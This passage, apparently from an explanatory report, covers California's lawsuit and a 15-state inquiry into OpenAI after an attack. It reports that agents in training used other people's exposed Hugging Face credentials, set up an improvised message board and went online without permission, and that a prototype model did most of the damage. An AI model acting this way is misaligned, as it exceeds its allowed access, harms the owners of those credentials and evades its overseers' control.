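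Bonta said OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own chronology gives this claim some support. In May, agents in training had already used an improvised message board and other people's exposed Hugging Face login details, and an internal team had noticed agents going online without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted a faster response, but attributes the attack to a rare combination of events. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

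A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI describes the model as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The difference matters because a law that applies only to released models would not have covered this prototype, which did most of the damage.
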